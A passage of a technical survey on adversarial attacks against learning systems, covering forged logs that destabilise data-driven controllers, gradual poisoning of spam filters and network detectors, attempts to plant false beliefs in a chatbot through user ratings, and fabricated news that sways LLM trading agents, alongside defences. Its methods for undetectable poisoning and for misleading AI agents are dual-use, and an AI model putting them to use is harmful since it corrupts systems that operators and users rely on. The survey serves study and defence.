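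Shen, Luo and colleagues did not consider an attacker who deceives the filter and the camera at the same time, which they regard as too difficult at present. But each sensor has its own weaknesses. Patterns on the road can mislead lane detection, although LD³ still stopped the car safely when this was the only attack. Lasers aimed at a lidar can make it detect a wall that isn't there or miss a real object, and Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this in *SLAMSpoof* to attack the matching of scans with the map. A filter that falls back on lidar whenever GPS looks suspicious would be exposed to this kind of attack.

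Lane markings also reveal only sideways errors. A false signal could hold the reported position still while the car drives on, or indicate the wrong turn at a junction. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) addresses such cases with an AI model that compares the reported movement with the camera's view. The study simulates attacks by altering recorded drives, and it assumes that the cameras and the car's speed sensor have not been tampered with.

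When LD³ detects a false position, it stops the car where it is, because a car without a trustworthy position cannot reliably find the hard shoulder. Stopping this way may be dangerous on a motorway, and an attacker who wants a stationary car in traffic, as in Choi's example, could try to trigger the detector on purpose.

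## Learned controllers: altered logs that make a machine unstable

In the attacks on traffic lights and cars, the adversary had to send false data while the system was running. An adversary can attack some controllers before they run, because engineers compute them from recorded measurements. If someone alters those records, the engineers derive a faulty control rule, and the machine later malfunctions even though every live reading is correct.

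### From a log to a feedback rule

A controller for a reactor or a heating system needs a rule that turns current measurements into an action. Engineers traditionally derive this rule from a mathematical model of the machine. In data-driven control, the planner (whoever designs the controller) runs an experiment instead. The planner applies a varied series of inputs, such as valve settings, and logs them with the resulting states, such as temperatures and pressures. Software computes a feedback rule from the log, and the planner installs it on the machine.

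The standard theory covers linear systems:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with u(t) = Kx(t).

Here x(t) contains the state values at step t and u(t) the inputs. The matrices A and B describe how the machine responds, and K is the planner's rule. Together the two equations give x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t), so each step multiplies the state by A + BK. An eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which it stretches the state in a particular direction. The closed loop is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the same condition as for λ in the floodgate example. A machine with four state values has four eigenvalues, and a single eigenvalue with a magnitude above 1 makes the loop unstable.

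### A log with doubled inputs

For example, a machine might have one state value x and one input u, and follow x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). Without a controller, any deviation from zero grows by 20% at each step. The planner doesn't know the coefficients of x and u (1.2 and 1), so they estimate both from the log and then choose the input that should bring the state to zero in one step.

| | Honest log | Log with doubled inputs |
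|---|---|---|
| Fitted system | 1.2x + u | 1.2x + 0.5u |
| Feedback rule | u = −1.2x | u = −2.4x |
| Expected loop factor | 0 | 0 |
| Actual loop factor | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2 |

The altered log doubles the real inputs but leaves their recorded effects unchanged, so the fitted input coefficient falls to 0.5. The resulting rule applies twice the correction it should, and the machine swings from side to side by growing amounts. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and reaches about 6.2 after ten steps.

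The altered log fits the wrong system perfectly, so a residual test like the one used in power grids would not detect the change. Halving every logged state would produce the same faulty rule. The harm comes from the mismatch between the log and the live readings, so if the live readings were also halved, the two errors would cancel out and the machine would run normally.

### Forging the states

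Planners choose the inputs, so they may notice if someone changes them. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers an adversary who rewrites only the logged states. This adversary can read the whole log but does not know A, B or the planner's design method. The proof assumes that the inputs varied enough to reveal how the machine behaves, and that the planner's rule stabilises the system described by the log.

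The adversary alters the log so that it appears to come from a machine with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number the adversary chooses. Each eigenvalue the planner expects is then the real one plus δ. With δ = −2, the machine in the example appears to follow −0.8x + u. Any rule that stabilises this apparent machine has an expected loop factor between −1 and 1, so the real factor, which is 2 higher, lies between 1 and 3. For example, a planner who sets u = 0.8x to cancel the apparent state gets a real factor of 2.

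The same argument works for any number of state values:

|real eigenvalue| ≥ |δ| − |expected eigenvalue| > 2 − 1 = 1.

If |δ| is at least 2, every linear rule that stabilises the apparent machine therefore destabilises the real one. Digge and colleagues also proved that no smaller uniform shift guarantees this, because some rule then stabilises both machines. But the planner may not choose such a rule. In the example, the planner always cancels the apparent state, which gives the real machine a factor of −δ, so a shift of 1 is enough to stop disturbances from dying out.

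In the simplest version of the forgery, the log consists of separate before-and-after pairs, and the adversary adds δ times each "before" state to the matching "after" state. This doesn't work in a continuous log, where every state ends one step and begins the next. There the adversary has to build the false states in order, and needs to know how the machine would have responded to each change Δ(k) made so far. They look for a weighted sum of logged steps whose states add up to Δ(k) and whose inputs add up to zero. Because the machine is linear, the same weights applied to the states one step later give AΔ(k). The next change is then

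Δ(k+1) = AΔ(k) + δ(x(k) + Δ(k)).

The forged log is exactly what the apparent machine would have produced from the same inputs. The adversary needs neither a model nor knowledge of the design method. Not needing to know the design method is the more important advance, since a noise-free log that is rich enough for the procedure is also rich enough to compute A and B.

### How large the forgery has to be

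Digge and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated chemical reactor with four state values, two inputs and a log of 15 steps. With δ = −2, a standard design program produced a rule and certified it as stabilising, but all four eigenvalues of the real loop had magnitudes above 1. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, though stronger noise required a larger shift.

The paper acknowledges that the change is relatively large, and in a continuous log it also grows exponentially. The reactor's published equations imply that the fastest-growing part of the forged states grows by about 58% per step and changes sign each time. Over 15 steps it grows nearly a thousandfold, compared with about twentyfold for the real reactor without a controller. Over 100 steps the factor would be about 10²⁰, which no sensor could report. Setting δ to +2 avoids the sign changes but more than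 triples the values at every step. An engineer who plotted such a log would probably notice something was wrong.

The version for separate pairs avoids this growth because each change is only twice the size of the preceding state. Logs assembled from many short trials are therefore easier to forge than one long recording. Digge and colleagues also suggest that a more selective attack could need smaller changes, since their shift moves all the eigenvalues and moving one would be enough to make the machine unstable.

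### Earlier attacks with smaller changes

Russo and Proutiere (2021) were the first to study this kind of poisoning, in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*. Their adversary knows the design method but not the machine, and makes limited changes to both the inputs and the measured outputs. They simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test system, with logs of 512 steps and random inputs. The table shows how often the resulting control loop was unstable and gives the size of each change relative to the original data.

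| Change to inputs | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

Random noise hardly affected the controller's performance, so the direction of the changes mattered here too. Russo and Proutiere concluded that strict checks on the input data could make the method much safer. The forged reactor log shows the limits of this advice, since large changes to the states alone are enough to cause instability. Russo and Proutiere's attack changed the outputs by at most 5.7% and aimed to worsen the planner's fit, not to cause instability directly.

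Anand (2025), in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, needed no model of the machine either. Anand's adversary picks a rule that would destabilise the real machine, invents a system that this rule would stabilise, and replaces the sensor readings with the invented system's states. But many rules can stabilise the same system, and Anand proved only that the harmful one is among those the planner's software could choose. Digge and colleagues removed this limitation by making every rule the software could choose harmful.

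### Checking a log for tampering

Grid operators can check their meter readings against each other because they know the matrix H, but a planner who knows nothing about the machine has no such reference. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that if an adversary could have altered part of a log, no test of the log alone can certify that it is genuine, because some altered logs are identical to an unaltered log from a different machine. This is true even if the planner knows that the adversary reached only a few sensors.

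Planners usually know something about the machine, however. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, consider a planner who knows the typical size of random disturbances and a range of plausible matrices A, but nothing about B. The planner computes an anomaly score, which measures how badly the best plausible model fits the log. Tsuboi and colleagues worked out which linear changes to the states, with or without an added constant, leave this score unchanged for any data.

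In the one-state example, the only such change is to reverse the sign of every state. The log then fits the model 1.2x − u, the planner sets u = 1.2x, and the real loop factor is 2.4. A planner who knew that opening the valve raises the temperature would spot this immediately. With several state values, the adversary can mix them in ways that are harder to spot. In a simulation on a benchmark system, the attack raised the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue to 2.674 and kept the anomaly score near zero. An earlier method with changes of similar size reached only 1.234, with a score of about 22,000.

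This stealth requires much more knowledge, because the adversary has to know A, B, the design method and every detail of the test. With that knowledge, they can prepare one fixed transformation and apply it to each reading on its way to the log, without seeing the rest of the data.

Anand suggests a defense against a simpler attack, in which the adversary adds the same constant to every reading. The design software needs a log in which no row of inputs or states is a weighted sum of the others. Anand proposes choosing the inputs so that a weighted sum of the rows is constant over time, expecting that an added constant would then make the log unusable and alert the planner. Anand's theorem does not prove this. With such inputs, only one value of the constant makes the log unusable, so the adversary could add a different one.

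### Who can write to the log

An adversary could alter the data during recording, transmission or storage. Stored logs are probably the easiest target, since a file may sit for months on an ordinary office computer, where employees, contractors or intruders could reach it without touching the machine. Stored logs are also easy to protect with a signature from the recording device, as in the river gauge example. The states in the reactor's log are only 64 numbers, few enough to keep on paper.

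Shinohara and colleagues assume that the planner can protect only some of the stored data. Their controller starts with only the protected data. Once the live inputs have varied enough, it uses the live readings to reconstruct the rest of the log and then switches to the full data. Under certain conditions, it eventually performs as well as a controller built from an accurate model. The protected sensors must be enough to determine the machine's state, and the live readings must be genuine. Until the switch, the controller cannot guarantee that quantities with unprotected logs will stay within safe limits.

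### Would a trial run expose the fault?

A trial run would usually expose an unstable loop quickly. If the expected eigenvalues are near zero and δ is −2, the actual ones are near 2, so a disturbance roughly doubles at each step and is about a thousand times larger after ten. The planner can start with a small disturbance, limit the inputs and keep a backup controller ready. Testing the rule in a simulator fitted to the same log would not reveal the instability, because the simulator would reproduce the false behaviour.

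The trial also depends on genuine live readings. Digge's and Tsuboi's adversaries stop tampering before the controller goes into service, but Anand points out that an adversary could keep sending false readings to hide the instability. An independent sensor or someone standing next to the machine could still detect it. Sending false readings also requires the adversary to keep access to the live system, which removes much of the advantage of altering a log in advance.

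A controller that is stable but performs badly is harder to catch than an unstable one. In a second attack, Anand altered the data to raise a penalty that combines deviations from the target with control effort. In a simulation with three state values, the penalty rose from 61.7 to 244.5. A planner without an accurate model might think the machine can do no better. This attack is probably more practical than causing instability for an adversary who wants to waste energy or wear out equipment.

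### What robust design costs

Robust controller synthesis means choosing a rule that works for a range of possible machines. Suppose the planner in the one-state example allows for an input coefficient anywhere from half to double its fitted value, and minimises the worst loop factor in that range.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest log | u = −1.2x, factor 0 | u = −0.96x, factor 0.24 |
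| Log with doubled inputs | u = −2.4x, factor −1.2 | u = −1.92x, factor −0.72 |

With an unaltered log, the robust rule leaves 24% of a disturbance after one step, while the ordinary rule removes all of it. With the altered log, the robust loop still swings, but the disturbance shrinks to about 4% after ten steps. The robust rule's performance penalty grows with the range of error the planner allows for. If the planner allows for error by a factor of more than about 3.3 in either direction, no fixed rule can stabilise every machine in the range.

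Robust design cannot produce a rule that works against a shift of 2. The planner would have to allow for both 1.2x + u and −0.8x + u, but any rule gives these two machines loop factors exactly 2 apart, which cannot both lie strictly between −1 and 1. The software would then report that no solution exists, so the planner would at least not install a dangerous controller. If the planner assumes a smaller error, the software may return a rule whose guarantee does not cover the real machine. *Data-driven linear quadratic regulator design for unknown linear systems* (2026) also assumes a limit on the attack's power to derive its conditions for stability under false data injection. The planner has to set such a limit from other knowledge of the machine, because an altered log can make the error look smaller than it is.

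## Detectors that retrain on the traffic they watch

Engineers usually compute a machine's control rule once, so an adversary has to alter the log before then. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and fraud models give an adversary many more chances because their operators keep retraining them on incoming data. Spammers change their wording, network traffic shifts with the hour and with new software, and customers start shopping in new places, so a model that stopped learning would miss new attacks and raise alarms about harmless changes. But much of the new data comes from strangers, and there is too much of it to check by hand. An adversary can therefore move the boundary of what counts as normal just by sending messages or traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes such an adversary as allowed to add data but not to change what is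 already stored.

### Making a spam filter block ordinary mail

SpamBayes, an email filter with over 700,000 downloads by 2008, learns which words are typical of spam. For each word w it computes

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. For rare words, the filter pulls this value towards a default. It then combines the values of the most telling words, at most 150, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a score up to 0.15 means legitimate, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between means "unsure".

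*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The messages are correctly labelled as spam in the training data, and retraining on them raises the spam score of every word they contain. The filter then starts to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox, and users may switch it off, which lets the attacker's advertisements through.

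For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages has a value of 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it has occurred in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its value is 0.68. The same attack raises the value of a word that occurs in 1,000 legitimate and 100 spam messages from 0.09 to only 0.16. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out that the attacker faces a trade-off, because the words that are easiest to shift are also the least likely to appear in future mail.

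In the experiment, 101 attack messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attackers took their word list from online discussion groups. A standard English dictionary worked less well because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack took more effort than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a limit on message length would have made the attack harder.

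A second attack blocks a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words the bid will probably contain, such as the competitor's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. This figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

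*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces real emails that resemble these attacks in having many rare words and no advertisement. The emails are some evidence that such attacks happen, but their senders may have had another purpose, such as testing which messages get through.

### Poisoning a network detector week by week

An attacker who wants to get past an intrusion detector needs it to miss things rather than to raise false alarms. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied this kind of poisoning and a defence against it. Their target was a detector for Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 sites. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which the traffic on all links together varies most. The detector treats the four strongest directions as normal and raises an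 alarm if

‖y − Py‖² > Q,

where y is the current traffic on 54 links, Py is the part of it that the four directions explain, and Q is a threshold. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, normally leaves a large unexplained part.

The attacker controls a router or some customers' computers at one site. Before the flood, they send junk traffic along the route the flood will take, mostly when that route is already busy. This increases the variation on the route, so when the operator retrains the detector at the end of the week, one of the directions it models as normal tilts towards that route. More of the later flood then fits the normal pattern, which leaves a smaller unexplained part.

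| Poisoning | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker sees one link | 28% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker sees all links and their future traffic | 38% |
| Three weeks, traffic raised by 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic raised by 15% a week | over 70% |

Rubinstein and colleagues call the gradual version the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice slowly heated water. The operator discarded flagged traffic before each retraining, but under the slower schedules this removed only about 5% of the junk. Each poisoned model then accepted more junk the following week. To reach a 50% miss rate in a single week, the attacker would have had to add about 18% at once. The same team had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that using more than four directions does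 not help.

The one-week tests used recorded traffic with artificial floods, but the boiling frog tests used simulated traffic because Abilene's real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The researchers argue that steady traffic should be the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure there more significant. That is reasonable, but the detector was also unreliable on real traffic even without an adversary.

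Their defence, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|.

The values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a MAD of 1.5. If an attacker changes the 14 to 50, the standard deviation rises to 17, while the MAD stays at 1.5. A few extreme readings therefore cannot tilt the normal directions much. ANTIDOTE also computes its alarm threshold from medians. Nelson reports that the two detectors performed similarly on clean data. With 10% junk traffic, PCA became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Junk in more than half of the five-minute intervals could still shift the medians.

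Some retrained detectors are harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) examined neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and judged them fairly robust to gradual poisoning.

### How far an adversary can push a moving mean

For a very simple detector, we can calculate how much poison an attack needs. Suppose the detector keeps the mean of n past data points and accepts any new point within a distance R of that mean. The adversary wants to move the mean until a particular attack falls inside the accepted region. The adversary's best strategy is to place every poison point at the edge of the region, in the direction of that attack.

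If the detector keeps all past points, the k-th poison point is one of n + k and moves the mean by R/(n + k). After m poison points, the mean has moved by

R/(n + 1) + R/(n + 2) + … + R/(n + m) ≈ R ln(1 + m/n).

Nelson and Joseph analysed this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave another proof. They also analysed a detector whose memory has a fixed size, so that each new point always has a weight of 1/n. Every poison point then moves the mean by R/n, and m of them move it by Rm/n. For n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

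| Distance to move | Poison points if the detector keeps everything | Poison points with a fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 |
| 2R | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5R | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

A detector that forgets old data adapts faster to legitimate changes in traffic, but this makes it easier to poison. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point closest to each new one. The mean still moved in proportion to m, and it moved even faster than Rm/n when the data had many features.

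The first row of the table is the most relevant to real attacks. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of attack on web servers and found that the mean had to move by only 0.06R to 0.18R for the detector to accept them. Keeping all the data hardly protects the detector over such short distances.

These numbers assume that all new points come from the adversary. If the adversary supplies only a share ν of them, honest points pull the mean back. When the mean has already moved by D, the next point moves it on average by

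(νR − (1 − ν)D) / n,

which reaches zero at D = Rν/(1 − ν). With 5% of the traffic, the adversary can never move the mean further than about 0.053R on average, however long they continue. The river gauge's average stalled for the same reason. To succeed with the 20 web attacks, an adversary would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack that needed 15.2%, and it succeeded with a share of 16% but failed with 14%.

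The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points. That assumption fails once the mean has moved far enough, because some honest points then lie outside the accepted region and no longer pull the mean back. The detector raises false alarms about these points, and the operator can monitor those alarms.

### Planning the whole attack

For the moving mean, pushing as hard as possible at every step is also the best plan overall. With more complex models, today's poison can make tomorrow's more or less effective, so planning helps. Zhang and colleagues, who treat the poisoning of a stream as a control problem, give the attacker a cost at each step t:

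gₜ = w · N(θₜ) + ‖aₜ − zₜ‖.

Here zₜ is the genuine item, aₜ is the attacker's altered version and θₜ is the current model. N is small when the model behaves as the attacker wants, and the weight w sets how much that matters compared with keeping the changes small. The attacker minimises the sum of γᵗgₜ over all steps, where γ is below 1 so that later steps count less.

The attacker plans ahead by drawing plausible future items from those seen so far and simulating the next few steps. It then applies only the first change of the best sequence before planning again. A method that looked only one step ahead did poorly by comparison. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attack policy by trial and error, and this policy works even if the attacker does not know the model's update rule.

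They proved that not knowing the true stream costs the attacker at most

γCε / (1 − γ)²,

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the stream. As the attacker sees more data, ε shrinks and the attack approaches the best possible one. The guarantee is weak at first, however. For γ = 0.99, it exceeds the highest possible total cost unless ε is below about 0.01. The attacker must also be able to alter items on their way to the model, which is more access than a spammer has.

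### Models that adapt during use

Some recent models update themselves while they classify new inputs, without waiting for labels. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps when conditions change, such as when a vision model trained on images from clear days has to work in fog. One common method adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. Another rescales each feature using its average and spread in the current batch of inputs.

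Rescaling lets one input directly affect the others. In a batch of ten, one input that is 10 too high raises the average by 1, which lowers the other nine relative to that average. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews attacks that exploit such methods and reports that a few malicious inputs can substantially reduce accuracy on standard tests. One of these attacks computes its inputs on a copy of the model and still works against several adaptation methods.

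Most earlier attacks caused widespread errors or errors throughout a class of inputs, which an operator would probably notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a stealthier attack, in which the adapted model misclassifies inputs that carry a chosen trigger but otherwise behaves almost normally, so overall accuracy changes little. Attackers usually plant such a trigger during training, but here they need only send inputs while the model is in use.

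### Learning from users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had posted racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't explain what the vulnerability was. It is well documented that users manipulated Tay's output, but not that they retrained its model. Many later accounts assume they did, and Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. But some of the posts repeated users' words on command, which requires no learning.

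An experiment with chatbot ratings provides better evidence. Companies use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots to collect training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could plant false information using only prompts and these buttons. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and answer with either a true statement or a false one, then approves the false one whenever it comes up. The coin flip matters because training changes little if the model already gives the false answer every time.

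The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% were poisoned. The results depended heavily on how they tested it:

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

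For the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers when the questions were open-ended. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 answers were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more likely. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, another common training method, which produced poisoned text in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but the numbers don't support that. They also showed that GPT-5 follows the coin-flip instruction, but they did not train it on the ratings, so it is unclear whether larger commercial models are vulnerable.

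In the multiple-choice tests, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned answers, not on their share. With 100 poisoned answers among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Honest data dilute poison only if they concern the same thing. Every honest point pulls on the moving mean, which limits the adversary, but a rating of a cake recipe has almost no effect on what the model learns about the stock market. Rare words in SpamBayes are vulnerable for the same reason.

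### Which defences hold

Delaying updates gives the operator time to test new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding data back, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. But delay alone does not remove poisoned data. The Abilene detector retrained only once a week, and the boiling frog attack still succeeded within three weeks. A long delay also leaves a spam filter out of date.

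A held-out set of trusted examples can reveal harmful updates. Nelson and colleagues trained small copies of SpamBayes with and without each new message and compared their errors on 50 other messages. Adding any of the dictionary messages made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while adding ordinary spam raised the average by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the dictionary messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. But the test could not detect the attack on a single future message, because the trusted set contained nothing like that message. Similarly, the poisoned chatbot's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A trusted set protects only the behaviour its examples cover, and an adversary may choose a target outside it.

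Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting SpamBayes's thresholds to the shifted scores. The filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam "unsure", which made it nearly useless.

Limiting each source's influence has the strongest mathematical support. By the formula above, capping each source at 5% of the training data would have been just enough to stop all 20 web attacks. However, the operator has to recognise sources reliably, because an adversary with ten accounts or hijacked computers could otherwise supply 50%. This cap would help little with chatbot ratings, where a few poisoned answers can be enough for an attack. Counting only a few ratings per account on similar prompts would be more useful, but Hillel and colleagues did not test this.

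Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model. In Kloft and Laskov's design, the detector stops learning and rolls back to a safe state if its false-alarm rate exceeds 0.5%. With this rule, an adversary who supplies 10% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.117R on average, compared with 0.111R if the detector accepted every honest point. The rule therefore closes most of the gap in the original limit. It works less well against poisoning that causes missed attacks without false alarms, because nothing triggers the rollback. The operator also needs a copy of the model from before the poisoning began, which may have been weeks earlier, and has to remove the poison from the stored data before retraining on them.

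## Trading programs and false news

Many trading programs read headlines and social media posts because prices react to news within seconds, and a program that waits for confirmation may trade too late. A trader who has sold shares on false news usually cannot reverse the sale, whereas an operator can replace a poisoned detector with an earlier version.

### 23 April 2013

In the best-known hoax of this kind, hijackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to report two explosions at the White House and say that Barack Obama was injured. The tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. New York time. Less than an hour earlier, AP staff had received a well-disguised phishing email, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, later claimed responsibility.

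The Dow Jones, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The broader S&P 500 fell 14 points to 1,563.03 (Newsday, 2013). Oil prices also fell, and investors moved money into US government bonds. The fall lasted three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which puts the lowest prices at about 1:10. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12, the president's press secretary said Obama was fine, and prices quickly recovered. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

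The fall took an estimated $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500. This figure values every share at the lower price, but only a small fraction were sold in those minutes, so the losses from actual sales were much smaller.

Press reports soon blamed trading programs that read news. Scientific American, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that these programs had treated the tweet as true and sold automatically. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but a person can also read one sentence and sell within three minutes, and many programs that don't read news sell when prices fall. The false tweet clearly caused the fall, and programs probably did some of the selling, but nobody has established how much. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many news-reading programs were involved.

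### How a fall feeds itself

The exchange keeps a list of waiting buy orders at different prices. Many come from market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell. If the price drops suddenly and these firms do not know why, they may withdraw their orders, so each further sale lowers the price more. Stop-loss orders, which automatically sell an investor's shares once the price falls to a set level, then add more sales.

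Suppose there are buy orders for 1,000 shares at each cent below the current price, and stop-loss orders for 500 shares at each cent. A sale of 5,000 shares lowers the price by 5 cents. This triggers stop-loss sales of 2,500 shares, which lower the price by another 2.5 cents, and so on until the total fall is 10 cents. Each round is half the size of the last, so the loop's λ is 0.5. If market makers withdraw and leave buy orders for only 400 shares at each cent, λ rises to 500/400 = 1.25 and each round is larger than the last. The fall continues until buyers return, the stop-loss orders run out or the exchange halts trading.

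In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour, without any false news. For half an hour, trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract was ten times its average volume while buy orders thinned out, according to FIA, a trade association for the futures industry. The rebound started at the time of an automatic trading pause at the futures exchange, according to slides from the US markets regulator, the SEC (2010). A pause interrupts the rounds of selling and gives buyers time to return. The same cycle of selling probably occurred on a smaller scale during the AP hoax in 2013, but regulators do not appear to have published a similar reconstruction of that day.

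### A false headline with no known attacker

On 7 April 2025, US shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m., posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. The television channel CNBC showed the headline, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, was soon up more than 3%. The White House then called the report fake news, and the gains disappeared. The report may have begun as a misunderstanding of an interview that morning, in which Hassett gave a noncommittal answer when asked about such a pause.

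This swing was several times larger than the fall in 2013, yet no attacker is known to have planted the headline. The market was already so sensitive to tariff news that nobody had to hijack an account or search for a perturbation to move it. A large rise was a plausible response to such news, since the S&P 500 rose by 9.5% when Trump announced a real 90-day pause two days later. The instability arose because traders acted on the report before anyone had checked it.

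### From a changed word to an invented arrest

In early experiments, researchers looked for the smallest change that would alter a model's prediction. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. The attacker retweeted a genuine message with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In one example, changing "filled" to "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The most consistent method reversed 16 to 17% of correct predictions, compared with 4.5 to 11.9% for random changes. These models predate today's trading agents, which use large language models to read the news and decide what to buy or sell.

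*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes two ways to alter headlines that people cannot see. One replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the software fails to match the headline to a share. The other adds invisible text that reverses the headline's tone. Altering headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation reduced returns by about 3% on average and annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not notice the loss. The attacker needs to alter a headline at the publisher or on its way to the program. Software that converts look-alike letters and removes invisible text should stop both attacks.

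An openly false report is harder to filter out. Wang and Saxena gave fabricated news about 15 US shares to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The news changed 62% of its decisions, while planted commands changed only 14%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. In a test on three shares, adding 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the effect. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, though they tested this on only one share. The more capable GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks.

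Selling after a chief executive's arrest is sensible if the report is true. The agent erred in trusting the report, and it had no second source to check it against.

Splitting the work among several agents helped in some designs. When three analysts reported to a fourth agent, which summarised their views for the trader, false news changed 9% of decisions. When the analysts debated first, it changed 74%, about the same as with a single agent. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a majority vote among three analysts after replacing 10% of the news with fabrications. The attack made the system sell on 0.7% of the days when it would not otherwise have sold, and buy on 44.2% of the days when it would not otherwise have bought. Buying was easier to trigger because on many of those days another analyst had already voted to buy, so the attacker needed only one more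 vote.

### Changed decisions and lost money

These attacks change many decisions, but they affect returns much less consistently. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent $5,000 to trade Nasdaq-100 shares in a replay of one month. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent trade Bitcoin for 60 days. The attacker in *AutoRedTrader* could also change the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or fearful, which someone who only posts news cannot do.

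| Study | Result without the attack | Result with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, about two years | 25% loss | 57% loss |
| Yan and colleagues, one month | 11.6% gain | 5.3% gain |
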